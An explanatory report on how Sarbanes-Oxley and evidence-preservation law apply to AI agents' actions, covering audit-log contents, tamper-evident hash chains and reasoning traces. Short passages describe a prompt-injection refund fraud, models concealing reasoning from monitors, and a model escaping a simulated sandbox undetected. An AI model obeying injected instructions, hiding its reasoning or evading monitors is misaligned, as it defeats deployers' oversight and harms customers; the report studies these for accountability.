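# Internal Controls and Record Retention for the Actions of AI Agents

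## Financial controls, litigation holds and AI agents

Internal controls are procedures that give a company reasonable assurance that it will prevent or detect errors and unauthorised acts. Examples include requiring two people to sign a large cheque and checking the ledger against the bank statement each month. Record retention means keeping evidence of what the company did, for a set time and in a form that outsiders can check. Both practices developed around human employees, but companies now also use AI agents to issue payments, change code and send messages. Someone must later be able to show what an agent did and on whose authority.

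Two bodies of US law already meet that need for human conduct. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to maintain and assess controls over their financial reporting. The law of evidence requires anyone who expects a lawsuit to keep relevant documents, which usually means suspending routine deletion, called a litigation hold. Legislators and judges developed both with people in mind, and it is unclear how much of either applies to software.

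### Agents, tools and the companies behind them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to take actions through tools, with little or no human involvement between decision and action. While a chatbot can draft an e-mail to a customer, an agent with the right tool can also send it. Developers give the model a list of tools with a short description of each. While working on a task, the model writes a structured request that names one tool and fills in the details, such as the order number and amount for a refund. Conventional software around the model carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Each such request to an outside system, whether for a payment, a database query or an e-mail, is called a tool call, and a task may need two of them or several hundred.

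Usually one organisation, the provider, supplies the model, and another, the deployer, puts the agent to work. The deployer decides which tools the agent may call, up to what limits, and which calls need a person's approval. These settings largely determine how independent the agent is. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that the same coding agent can work through many steps from a single prompt or stop for permission along the way, depending on its configuration.

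Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, also provides the best public measure of how much agents now take actions as well as give advice. The study covers 177,436 tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside systems. It separates tools that only read data or help with analysis from "action" tools, which change something outside the agent by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (A summary by the UK AI Security Institute, *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%.) Among tools from registered companies, the share rose more, from 21% to 71%.

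These are downloads from public software registries, however, and a download shows only that a developer installed a tool, not that an agent used it. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. They also leave out the private tools that companies build, where much of the sensitive work probably happens. Software development tools account for about 90% of downloads. Payment tools are a small category by comparison, but the number of public servers that give agents a way to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

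Many deployers still let their agents take only a few steps without human intervention. In one survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% typically allowed no more than ten. Even so, agents in live use have deleted working databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

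### Enron, WorldCom and the shredding at Arthur Andersen

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act came out of a run of accounting scandals, the first of which was Enron's. Enron was a Houston pipeline company that had become a trader of electricity and other commodities. An investigation commissioned by its own board found that it had apparently used thousands of off-the-book entities to overstate profits and understate debts. The Senate Judiciary Committee described the company's collapse in *The Corporate and Criminal Fraud Accountability Act of 2002* (2002). On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million. Six days later the federal securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), began an investigation. On November 8 Enron disclosed that it had overstated four years of earnings by $586 million and had never publicly reported $3 billion of obligations. Within a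 month it was bankrupt, and its shares, which had traded near $90, were falling to less than $1.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron and also earned fees for advising it on some of the transactions in question. On October 23, the day after the SEC investigation began, Andersen partners began what the later indictment called a "wholesale destruction of documents" in Houston. Staff were told to work overtime if necessary. The indictment also described efforts to purge hard drives and e-mail, and similar efforts in Portland, Chicago and London.

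Prosecutors found the law on destroying evidence surprisingly limited. The provision they used against Andersen made it a crime to persuade another person to destroy documents, but not to destroy them oneself. Other provisions applied only to particular kinds of cases, or only to destruction closely tied to a court proceeding. The Senate Judiciary Committee also noted that no statute clearly required accountants to keep even the basic working papers supporting an audit.

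A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002, and by the following year the firm was "all but gone" (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the trial judge's instructions to the jury "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing" (quoted in *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents*, 2005). Andersen had told its employees to follow its document retention policy, which called for destroying documents, when it knew that an SEC investigation was imminent (SCOTUSblog, *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States*). The Court accepted that such policies are common in business. It also said that a manager who tells staff to comply with a valid policy ordinarily does nothing wrong (quoted in Washington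 Legal Foundation, 2005). Routine deletion is lawful, but whether a particular deletion was a crime depends on what the company knew and intended at the time. This problem arises early with agent logs because many logging systems delete old entries automatically.

Congress had acted long before that ruling. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Accountability* (2002), reform began with Enron, lost momentum, and regained it in late June 2002, when news broke that WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had booked billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. Only three members of Congress voted against the Act, and President Bush signed it on July 30. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC, to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies.

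Four sections of the statute, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–204* (2002), bear most directly on controls and records:

- Section 302 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report, and to state that they are responsible for internal controls and have recently evaluated them.
- Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year (404(a)) and an outside auditor to attest to that assessment (404(b)), though Congress later exempted many smaller companies from the auditor's part, as GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains.
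- Section 802 makes it a crime, with up to 20 years in prison, to destroy or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, and requires auditors to keep their working papers for five years.
- Section 906 adds criminal penalties for an officer who certifies a report knowing that it falls short: up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so wilfully.

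Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act addresses the Andersen problem fairly directly. It covers a person who shreds documents alone, and it applies even when an investigation is only contemplated.

### The duty to preserve evidence

Judges created the second regime, which is much older. Lawyers commonly trace it to an English case of 1722, *Armory v. Delamirie*. A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop for valuation, where the apprentice removed the stones. The shop would not return them, and the boy sued. Since the goldsmith did not produce the stones, the Chief Justice told the jury to presume that they were of the finest quality and to set the damages accordingly. The principle was that a party who keeps evidence from the court should not profit from its absence. American courts adopted this principle and extended it, so that the duty to preserve evidence now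 begins once a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be well before anyone files a suit. A breach of this duty is called spoliation. Federal courts can respond with several sanctions, and for electronic records they now look mainly to Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The best-known sanction is the adverse inference, under which the jury may or must presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that lost it.

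This duty is broader than Sarbanes-Oxley in that it binds private companies and individuals as well as public companies. It is also narrower, since it applies only once a dispute is foreseeable and generally does not require anyone to create records. Both can apply at once, because Section 802 expressly leaves in place any other legal duty to keep documents.

### Four jobs

Between them the two regimes do four jobs, and they divide the work unevenly.

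| Job | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Duty to preserve evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make a record | Management assesses its financial controls every year and reports the result | Generally no duty to create one |
| Vouch for it | Officers certify; at larger companies an outside auditor attests | Nobody does so in advance; a witness may have to explain the record in court |
| Keep it | Auditors keep working papers for a fixed period | Each party suspends deletion once it reasonably anticipates a suit |
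| Punish its loss | Fines and prison for destruction with intent to obstruct | Court sanctions, up to an adverse inference or worse |

It helps to distinguish between recording actions, auditing the records and preserving them, because each can fail while the others succeed. Enron had audited accounts, but the auditing failed. Andersen's staff shredded documents that should have been preserved. A company that deploys AI agents could fail at recording by logging nothing useful, which would leave little evidence for the duty of preservation to cover.

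Agents also add the most work to the first and third jobs. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents handle new clients. They argue that logging every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would make storage and processing impractically expensive. The data are also scattered among several companies that do not share them. They recommend logging selectively and monitoring the riskiest uses most closely. This approach makes sense for catching failures as they happen, but it is less suitable for a company that may have to reconstruct a particular action in court, because nobody knows in advance which action that will be.

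### What both regimes assume about people

The most important difference is that both regimes assume human actors, whom a court can question and punish. Section 302 certifications rest on what the signing officer knows. Section 802 applies to a person who acts "knowingly" and with intent to obstruct, and the Andersen conviction was overturned because the jury instructions were too loose about that state of mind. People also faced the consequences. In a separate article, Brickey (2003) reported that Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit had been convicted of obstruction, four former Enron executives had pleaded guilty to fraud charges, and the chief financial officer was awaiting trial on 98 counts.

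None of this works on an agent directly. It has no salary to lose and cannot go to prison or testify under oath. An investigator can ask the model months later why it made a payment, but the answer will be newly generated text. The model will usually have no access to what happened unless someone supplies the old log, and by then the provider may have replaced the model with a newer version. A human clerk can fill gaps in a poor file from memory, but an agent's file may be the only record of what it did.

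Kolt (2026) reaches a related conclusion in *Governing AI Agents*, drawing on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. The usual remedies for an unreliable human agent are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not be effective for AI agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which operate at unprecedented speed and scale. People still choose an agent's tools, set its limits and decide what to log. Any regime that borrows from Sarbanes-Oxley or from the law of evidence has to direct its questions and penalties at these people, even though they may have known nothing about the disputed action.

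### A refund to the wrong person

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers, running on a model from an outside provider. The retailer, as the deployer, allows the agent to refund up to $500 without approval, and a supervisor must approve anything larger. A customer returns a coat and asks for $450 back. The agent makes one tool call to look up the order and picks the record of another customer with a similar name. It then makes a second call, to the payment system, which sends the $450 to that other customer. Because the amount is under the limit, no employee sees the refund before it goes out.

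The $450 payment is far too small to affect a public company's accounts, but the rule that allowed it could, because the agent may handle thousands of refunds a week under that rule and can repeat the mistake in any of them.

Eight months later, the customer who was owed the money sues the retailer in federal court, both for the price of the coat and on behalf of other customers whose refunds never reached them. No employee remembers the transaction, since none took part in it. The payment company can show that $450 left the retailer's account and where it went. The retailer can show why the money went there, and who had authorised the agent to send it, only from records it made at the time and has not since deleted.

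## What a record of an agent's action must contain

The retailer in the refund case must show an outsider, such as an auditor, a judge or the other side's lawyer, why $450 went to the wrong customer. None of these people saw the payment happen. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence they need and distinguishes accountability, auditing and auditability. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system followed its rules and who is responsible if it did not. Auditing is the work of determining this. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for that work to succeed.

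### Five parts of a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from the finding that an auditor has to deliver and work back to the evidence behind it. They write the finding as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

The five parts of the record are the action under audit (s), the context in which it happened (c), the ruling of "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy (ν), the chain of people and components responsible (r), and the record's protection against later changes (σ). Each part needs its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

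Action recoverability is how fully a log lets an auditor reconstruct what the agent did. A log may list every database query an agent made but omit the search terms and the data returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct any of the queries. The paper therefore uses two measures: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary details the log preserves for each of those actions.

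A record must cover every phase of an agent's run, including blocked attempts and human approvals. Suppose a log shows that an agent read some customer records and then sent an e-mail, but omits that the agent first tried to send a different e-mail, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded version. An auditor reading this log cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get around the check. The number of missing steps matters as well as the share of phases covered, since two logs may each cover 90% of the phases while one lacks a single step and the other lacks a thousand.

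Policy checkability, which supplies ν, means that someone can determine mechanically from the record whether the agent followed a rule. The framework handles only structural rules, such as "this tool requires prior approval". A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer requires judgement, and the paper leaves such rules as an open problem.

Responsibility attribution supplies r by tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to the person whose request started it. Evidence integrity supplies σ and ranges from an ordinary database table, which an insider can edit unnoticed, to digitally signed entries that outsiders can verify. The other four dimensions depend on integrity, because a detailed record proves little if someone could have changed it undetected.

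The paper argues that each dimension can fail while the other four hold, and that other candidates either reduce to one of the five or, like privacy, limit how a company may collect evidence. It acknowledges that there is no formal proof that the list is complete. It also gives no guidance on how high a system must score to count as auditable, so a company that adopts the framework must set its own thresholds.

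### Two entries for one refund

A poor log entry for the refund might read "14:02, refund agent, refund issued, success". The table compares it with an adequate set of entries for the same event.

| Field | Poor entry | Adequate entries | What an auditor can then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:02 | 14:02:11 UTC for the permission, 14:02:12 for the payment | In what order things happened |
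| Request | Missing | Customer A, logged in, asks for $450 for order 1107 | Who was owed the money |
| Lookup | Missing | Search by surname, two matches, agent selects order 1170 | Where the mistake occurred |
| Payment | "Refund issued" | $450 to Customer B for order 1170 | Whether the right person got the right amount |
| Rule | Missing | Refund rule, version 7: approval needed above $500 | Which limit applied that day |
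| Approval | Missing | Not required, none given | Whether anyone had to approve, and did |
| Authority | "Refund agent" | Customer A, retailer (with the rule's named owner), refund agent, payment tool | Who answers for the payment |
| Model | Missing | Model version, prompt version, settings | Whether a later change altered the agent's behaviour |
| Result | "Success" | Payment company's confirmation number | Whether the money moved |
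| Protection | Editable database row | Signed entry | Whether someone could have changed it unnoticed |

Suppose that besides the $500 approval rule, the retailer has a payee rule requiring refunds to go to the customer who returned the goods. An auditor can't tell from the poor entry whether the refund complied with either rule, because the entry contains no amount and no names. The word "success" means only that the payment tool ran without an error.

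The poor log scores low on the paper's measures. The agent took two relevant actions, the lookup and the payment, and the log contains only one, so its coverage is 1/2. If reconstructing a payment takes four details (order, amount, payee and result), the entry has one, so its fidelity is 1/4. The log doesn't contain enough to decide whether the agent followed either of the two rules.

With the adequate entries, the auditor can complete the verdict. The action is a $450 payment to Customer B, and the context is one lookup followed by one payment, with no retry. The agent complied with the approval rule but violated the payee rule. Responsibility traces back through the retailer's rule to Customer A's request. The signature protects the record.

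The approval field should read "not required" instead of being blank, because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the refund or that nobody recorded the approval. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their own coverage measure cannot distinguish these cases. Permission and payment also need separate entries, because an entry reading "allowed" does not prove that the payment went out. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a service that records each decision to allow or refuse a tool call before it answers the agent. When Shaw deliberately caused faults, 287 requests were recorded even though the agent's side never got an answer.

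### Why more entries do not make up for a missing field

The framework's one formal proposition gives a condition under which a rule cannot be checked. If any field needed to apply the rule is missing from the record of every step in the run that could have supplied it, the ruling is ⊥, or "undecidable". This follows because a ruling needs all the required fields, and no combination of those records contains them all.

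Nian and colleagues say their result is not deep, but it matters in practice because it holds regardless of the number of entries. A retailer that makes 5,000 refunds a week has about 175,000 entries after eight months. If the log format has no field for the payee, the retailer cannot use the log to check any of them against the payee rule.

Outside records can sometimes supply the missing information. The payment company's statement shows the amount and the recipient, which is enough to establish that a $450 refund needed no approval under a $500 limit. It does not show who asked for the refund, so a reviewer still cannot tell whether the agent followed the payee rule.

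A company should list the rules it may later have to prove it followed, and derive the log's fields from that list. This also limits selective logging, which Srikumar and Nguyen recommend because full logs cost so much. Dropping long passages of text that no rule depends on does little harm, but omitting even a short field such as the payee can make it impossible to judge a whole class of actions.

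It is hard to say how many deployed agents fall short. Nian and colleagues contend that an auditor's basic questions about most of them cannot be answered with confidence, and that their logs often omit retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. They scanned six prominent open-source agent projects and found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept a model's input without checking it. Weak security makes trustworthy records less likely, but the scan did not measure the records themselves and covered no commercial systems.

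### Fingerprints or full text

Agent logs have no settled format yet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also publishes drafts that anyone may submit. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), last revised in August 2026, is the fullest of these drafts on agent logging. It is one author's proposal, and the IETF listed the original March version as an individual draft that no working stream had adopted.

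Sharif's format requires twelve fields in every entry, including the time, the agent's identity and software version, the session, the type of action, its outcome, and whether the entry was written before or after the action. An entry for a tool call must also name the tool. To protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log, so the entry contains a hash of what the agent sent to the tool. A hash is a short string computed from the data. The same data always give the same hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.

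The draft's example of a £500 payment, recorded in six entries, shows the drawback of this choice. The entries record that the agent screened the payment against a sanctions list, which policy governed the decision, which model made it and that the payment tool ran. The amount appears only in a field for the action's estimated cost, and the recipient's name doesn't appear at all. If the retailer logged its refunds this way and kept no other records, an auditor couldn't determine whether any of them followed the payee rule.

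Sharif says companies that need the raw data should store them in a separate system, linked to the log by each entry's number. An auditor can then use the hash to check whether the stored text is the original. If someone has deleted that text, an auditor who suspects that the money went to Customer B can still build the request that the agent would have sent, compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. This works only if the auditor can reproduce the request exactly, down to its formatting.

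International guidance on managing agents, published in July 2026, instead advises developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. It also recommends an interface through which users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Such a log would settle the refund case, but it would also contain customers' names and payment details, which would make it a target for thieves and a burden under privacy law.

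Sharif's draft is stricter about timing than the July guidance. It requires a log entry before the event whenever an action is refused or passed to a human, because a refusal logged afterwards does not prove that anything was stopped. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft extends this requirement to every payment. The July guidance prescribes no log format, but it is stronger on responsibilities: developers build the logging, deployers adapt it to their own use, and whoever coordinates several agents keeps their logs consistent.

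A company can combine the two approaches by keeping short entries without personal data in a protected log and the full text in a restricted store, with hashes to connect them. For a dispute like the refund case, the restricted store matters most. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (2026), a rival IETF draft by Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, is built around the conversation, including the messages exchanged. Its February version expired in August.

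### From the customer to the payment tool

In the simple version of the refund case, the chain of authority is short. The customer asks for a refund, the retailer's rule permits it, the agent decides to grant it and the payment tool issues it. Larger systems divide the work further. A main agent might ask a specialised sub-agent to look up the order, and the sub-agent might pick the wrong customer. If the log contains only the main agent's payment, an investigator will look for the fault in the main agent rather than the sub-agent.

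*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes five layers through which authority passes: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents, and the tool. In a well-designed system, authority never increases from one layer to the next, so a sub-agent cannot approve a larger refund than the main agent could. For each tool call, the paper proposes recording the full chain of authority, the operation, its target and arguments, the limits of the delegated authority, the time and session, and where the relevant information came from.

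That last item matters because an agent may get its authority from one party and its information from another. Suppose a fraudster sends the retailer an e-mail with a hidden instruction to refund a stranger's card, and the agent obeys it while handling a real return, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. A record of delegation alone would look normal, since the retailer did authorise the agent to pay refunds. Only a record of the information's source would show that the card number came from someone with no authority.

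Recording the whole chain is still difficult. In tests reported by Nian and colleagues, a logging layer in front of the tools captured the component that made each call, but not everyone upstream of it. Sharif's format has a delegation entry containing the receiving agent's identity and a hash of the task description, but it defines no field for the user who made the original request. According to another IETF draft, on audit architecture, existing systems log isolated events, whereas auditing an agent requires linking intent, delegation, authorisation and execution.

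The record must name a person for the deployer's place in the chain. The refund agent runs under a standing rule that someone approved once, and that person may since have changed jobs. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls for a named person on every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. A committee or a job title is not enough under this proposal, because someone must be able to ask the decision's owner later why they made it. The paper mainly addresses AI laboratories, but it puts the same questions to companies that use AI.

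The refund agent's register entry would give the owner's name, the date of approval, any objections raised at the time, the $500 limit and the person who can switch the agent off. It should also state the agent's purpose, for example "to refund returned goods to the buyer". If the agent started making goodwill payments of $100 to anyone who complained, no payment would break the limit, and an auditor would need the stated purpose to see the problem. Sharif's draft recommends recording a pseudonym or role instead of the real name of anyone who overrides an agent. A company that follows this advice has to keep a separate list of who held each role and when.

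### Model version, prompt and replay

An agent can behave differently after a small change to the model version, the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of its tools, or settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. To determine whether the retailer caused the mistake by rewriting the prompt in March, an auditor needs to know which prompt was in use on the day of the mistake.

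Sharif's draft requires each record to include the version of the agent's software, but makes the identity of the model optional. It also recommends recording a hash of the agent's configuration at the start of each session. The deployer still has to keep a copy of every version of the prompt, because the hash can only confirm that a stored prompt is the right one and cannot be used to recover the text.

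Even with all of this on file, an investigator who runs the agent again may not see it repeat the mistake. Models usually pick each word partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and those differences can depend on what else the server is processing. One different word early on can change everything after it. The provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model.

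After eight months, the order database will also have changed, with new customers added and the refund marked as paid. The investigator can give the agent the stored results of the original tool calls instead of running the calls again, which also avoids paying out another $450. But if the agent makes a different call this time, there will be no stored result to return.

Replays are therefore better evidence of what an agent tends to do than of what it did. If the agent chose the wrong customer in 30 of 100 replays, the retailer would have good reason to suspect the prompt or the lookup tool. Even if it chose correctly in all 100, the original mistake would still have happened, and only a record made at the time can establish that it did.

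### Reasoning traces as evidence

Before acting, a model often writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. In the refund case, the model might write that order 1170 matches the customer's surname and that $450 is under the limit. The trace resembles a clerk's note on the file, but it may not give the actual reason for the payment.

Many deployers cannot log the reasoning trace itself. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 paper that surveys providers' documentation as of May, found that OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning but not the original text. It also found that Anthropic offers either the full text or a summary, though some of its models omit both by default. A summary is even further removed than the full text from whatever produced the action.

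Even the full text of a reasoning trace explains an action only if the model relied on it, and recent models can do more without it. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

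In one of the institute's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models the institute had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student up to about six minutes. Choosing between two customers with similar names is far easier, so a model could do it without any of its reasoning appearing in the trace.

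The institute also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use, without such an instruction.

OpenAI researchers also expect reasoning traces to become less useful as models grow more capable. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examines what drives models' abilities to reason without visible text and to control what the text contains. Models that are better at predicting text after their initial training tend to reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase its control over what it writes. The paper describes both abilities as imperfect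 proxies for how well people can monitor a model.

A model's written reasoning can also fail to show an investigator the model's motives, even when the model needs that reasoning to reach its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes which steps a model took from why it gave a certain answer. The trace might correctly list the two orders and the comparison between them without revealing why the model preferred order 1170.

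An explanation the agent gives months later is weaker still, because the model has no memory of the action beyond the old log. The explanation may give the auditor something to check, such as a confusing field in the order database, but the auditor has to find support for it elsewhere.

Traces are still useful. A trace that the system stored before the payment is at least a record from the time, and if it contains a bad reason, such as a plan to avoid the approval limit, investigators have a strong lead. A trace with only good reasons is much weaker evidence that the agent acted properly. Records of actions have limits too. The institute had models try to escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox, with a monitor that had access only to their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its actual attempts, while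 earlier models stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try.

In the refund case, uncertainty about the agent's motive does not affect the verdict V. An auditor can establish that the payment broke the payee rule, and who was responsible for the agent, without knowing why the model chose order 1170. The retailer does need to know the cause to fix the fault, but it will probably learn more from repeated tests of the agent than from the trace.

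### When the log is missing

Sometimes the log is lost, or an agent's output ends up in an e-mail or report with no record of its origin. Nian and colleagues report experiments on how much an investigator can recover from the output alone. Their method, implicit execution tracing, works like a watermark. It slightly shifts each agent's choice of words in a pattern set by a secret key, so someone who holds the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text.

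In tests on groups of four to six agents arranged in chains, stars and trees, the method attributed between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The passages it marked out overlapped with the true ones by 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is a perfect match. It also recovered the order in which the agents' passages followed one another, scoring 0.912 to 0.949 for similarity to the true order.

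Results were much worse in a separate test with all the agents' identifiers removed. Scores for attributing text to agents fell to between 21.51% and 24.45%, while the comparison methods scored 0% to 4.17%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. The comparison methods scored well below that, which suggests that the measure is stricter than a count of correct guesses. Even so, scores of 21% to 24% are too low to justify assigning blame.

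The method also has to be in place before the agents write anything, so it cannot help a company that discovers the gap afterwards. The researchers tested accidental damage, such as shuffled boundaries and redactions, but not deliberate attempts to erase the signal. They built the method themselves, and nobody outside the group has replicated the results yet.

Watermarking can show who wrote a text, but no later analysis can restore a field that nobody recorded and that left no trace in the surviving text. If the retailer had lost its log but kept the e-mail confirming the refund, a watermark might identify which of its agents wrote the e-mail, but not which orders the agent had compared, what limit applied that day or who had set it. Signing an old log today is similarly limited, because the signature cannot show that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

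## Keeping the log complete and unaltered

The retailer has to protect its refund log starting with the first entry. Someone might change an entry, for example by replacing Customer B's name with Customer A's. Entries might also go missing, perhaps only because a server crashed. Since the 1990s, engineers have had good tools for detecting changes, but those tools can easily fail to detect a missing entry.

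### How a tamper-evident log works

A log is tamper-evident if people can detect later changes to it. The usual method is a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its hash, and the two bars mean joining two pieces of data end to end. SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The software must write every entry in one fixed format, because even an extra space would change the hash.

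The refund might produce the three entries below. The four-character hashes are made up, and real ones have 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Data that go into the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent selects order 1170 | 0000 and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Refund rule permits $450 to Customer B | 7c1e and entry 2 | a904 |
| 3 | Payment company confirms $450 to Customer B | a904 and entry 3 | 35bd |

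Suppose an employee later changes "Customer B" to "Customer A" in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes its hash gets e20f instead of a904 and knows that something has changed. If the employee also replaces the stored hash with e20f, entry 3 no longer matches, because its hash depended on a904. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute the hash of every later entry. Recomputing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who can rewrite the whole log can do it in moments.

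Digital signatures make it harder for an employee to alter the log undetected. The logging software signs each hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The employee would need the private key to sign an altered log, but anyone who holds that key can still rewrite the log and sign the new version.

A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without reading the rest. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, is left. To prove that one entry belongs to a tree of 100,000, the retailer supplies the entry and about 17 hashes, and the auditor uses them to recompute the root. The retailer can therefore prove one refund without handing over other customers' records. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) reports building and signing a tree of 100,000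 records in 97 milliseconds and checking one record against it in about four microseconds.

Finally, the retailer can regularly send the latest root or hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. This checkpoint contains no customer data. If the retailer later rewrites an entry made before the checkpoint, its log will no longer match the checkpoint the outside party holds.

| What happens to the log | Hash chain alone | Chain with signatures | Checkpoint held outside |
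|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits an old entry and nothing else | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits an old entry and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detected, unless they have the key | Detected, if the entry is older than the checkpoint |
| The newest entries disappear | Missed | Missed | Detected, if they are older than the checkpoint |
| The company shows different versions to different people | Missed | Missed | Detected, if both compare their version with it |
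| The software writes a false entry to begin with | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested such layers by tampering with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the final entry, because no later entry depended on its hash. Adding Merkle trees caught those too, but only the outside checkpoint exposed a second, conflicting version of the log. The simulated attacker can't have recomputed the later hashes, because the chain alone would then have caught none of the edits. The test therefore gives little evidence of how well these layers would detect tampering by a skilled insider, who could recompute them.

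The same paper compares places to keep checkpoints. It describes a hash chain in write-once storage as sufficient for internal audits, while two companies that agree on an auditor in advance may do best with a timestamping service or a shared public log. It recommends a public blockchain, which its own system uses, for parties who have not agreed on anyone to trust. With one checkpoint per 100 entries, the projected cost for 100,000 entries was $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The retailer already has an outside auditor, so it probably needs neither network.

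An insider can still rewrite entries newer than the last checkpoint. At one entry a second and 100 entries per checkpoint, the insider has up to 100 seconds to do so. In the system Shaw tested, several hundred entries at a time were sometimes not yet covered by a checkpoint.

### A shorter chain still verifies

If entry 3 is deleted from the refund log, the hashes of entries 1 and 2 are still correct and the chain still passes verification. The log then shows permission to pay $450 but no record that the money was paid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports this weakness in its own system. The system detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's time, tool or model, but it missed deletions from the end of the chain because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

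An ordinary crash could erase the newest entries, just as a dishonest employee could. To save time, a database can report an entry as stored while it is still in memory, and write it to disk a moment later. If the database crashes before that write, the entry is lost.

A second copy of the log helps only if it is up to date. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes a system in which a second process copied the log byte for byte. When Arslan killed the main process while it was working and switched to the copy, one of 40 acknowledged entries was missing, but the log still passed verification.

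### No answer before the record

The remedy is to store the record before the action can happen, as the service that Shaw tested does. Before each tool call, the agent's software requests permission from the service. The service checks the company's rules, writes its decision to a hash chain in a database, and returns the decision only after the database confirms that the entry is on disk. If it can't store the entry, it replies that it is unavailable and gives no decision.

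Shaw tested whether the rule held under stress by causing 13 kinds of fault, including crashing or freezing the database, cutting or slowing the network to it, filling its storage, and killing the service. There were five runs for each kind of fault and five with no fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at about 30 requests a second, with the fault usually active for 20 seconds in the middle. The software sending the requests kept its own list of the answers it received, and a separate checker later compared that list with the chain.

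Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 were refused because the service was unavailable, and 1,668 got no answer. The checker found every decision in the chains exactly once and no entry without a matching request. All 70 chains passed verification. When the storage filled up, the service kept making decisions until the last 512 kilobytes were gone, then refused every request.

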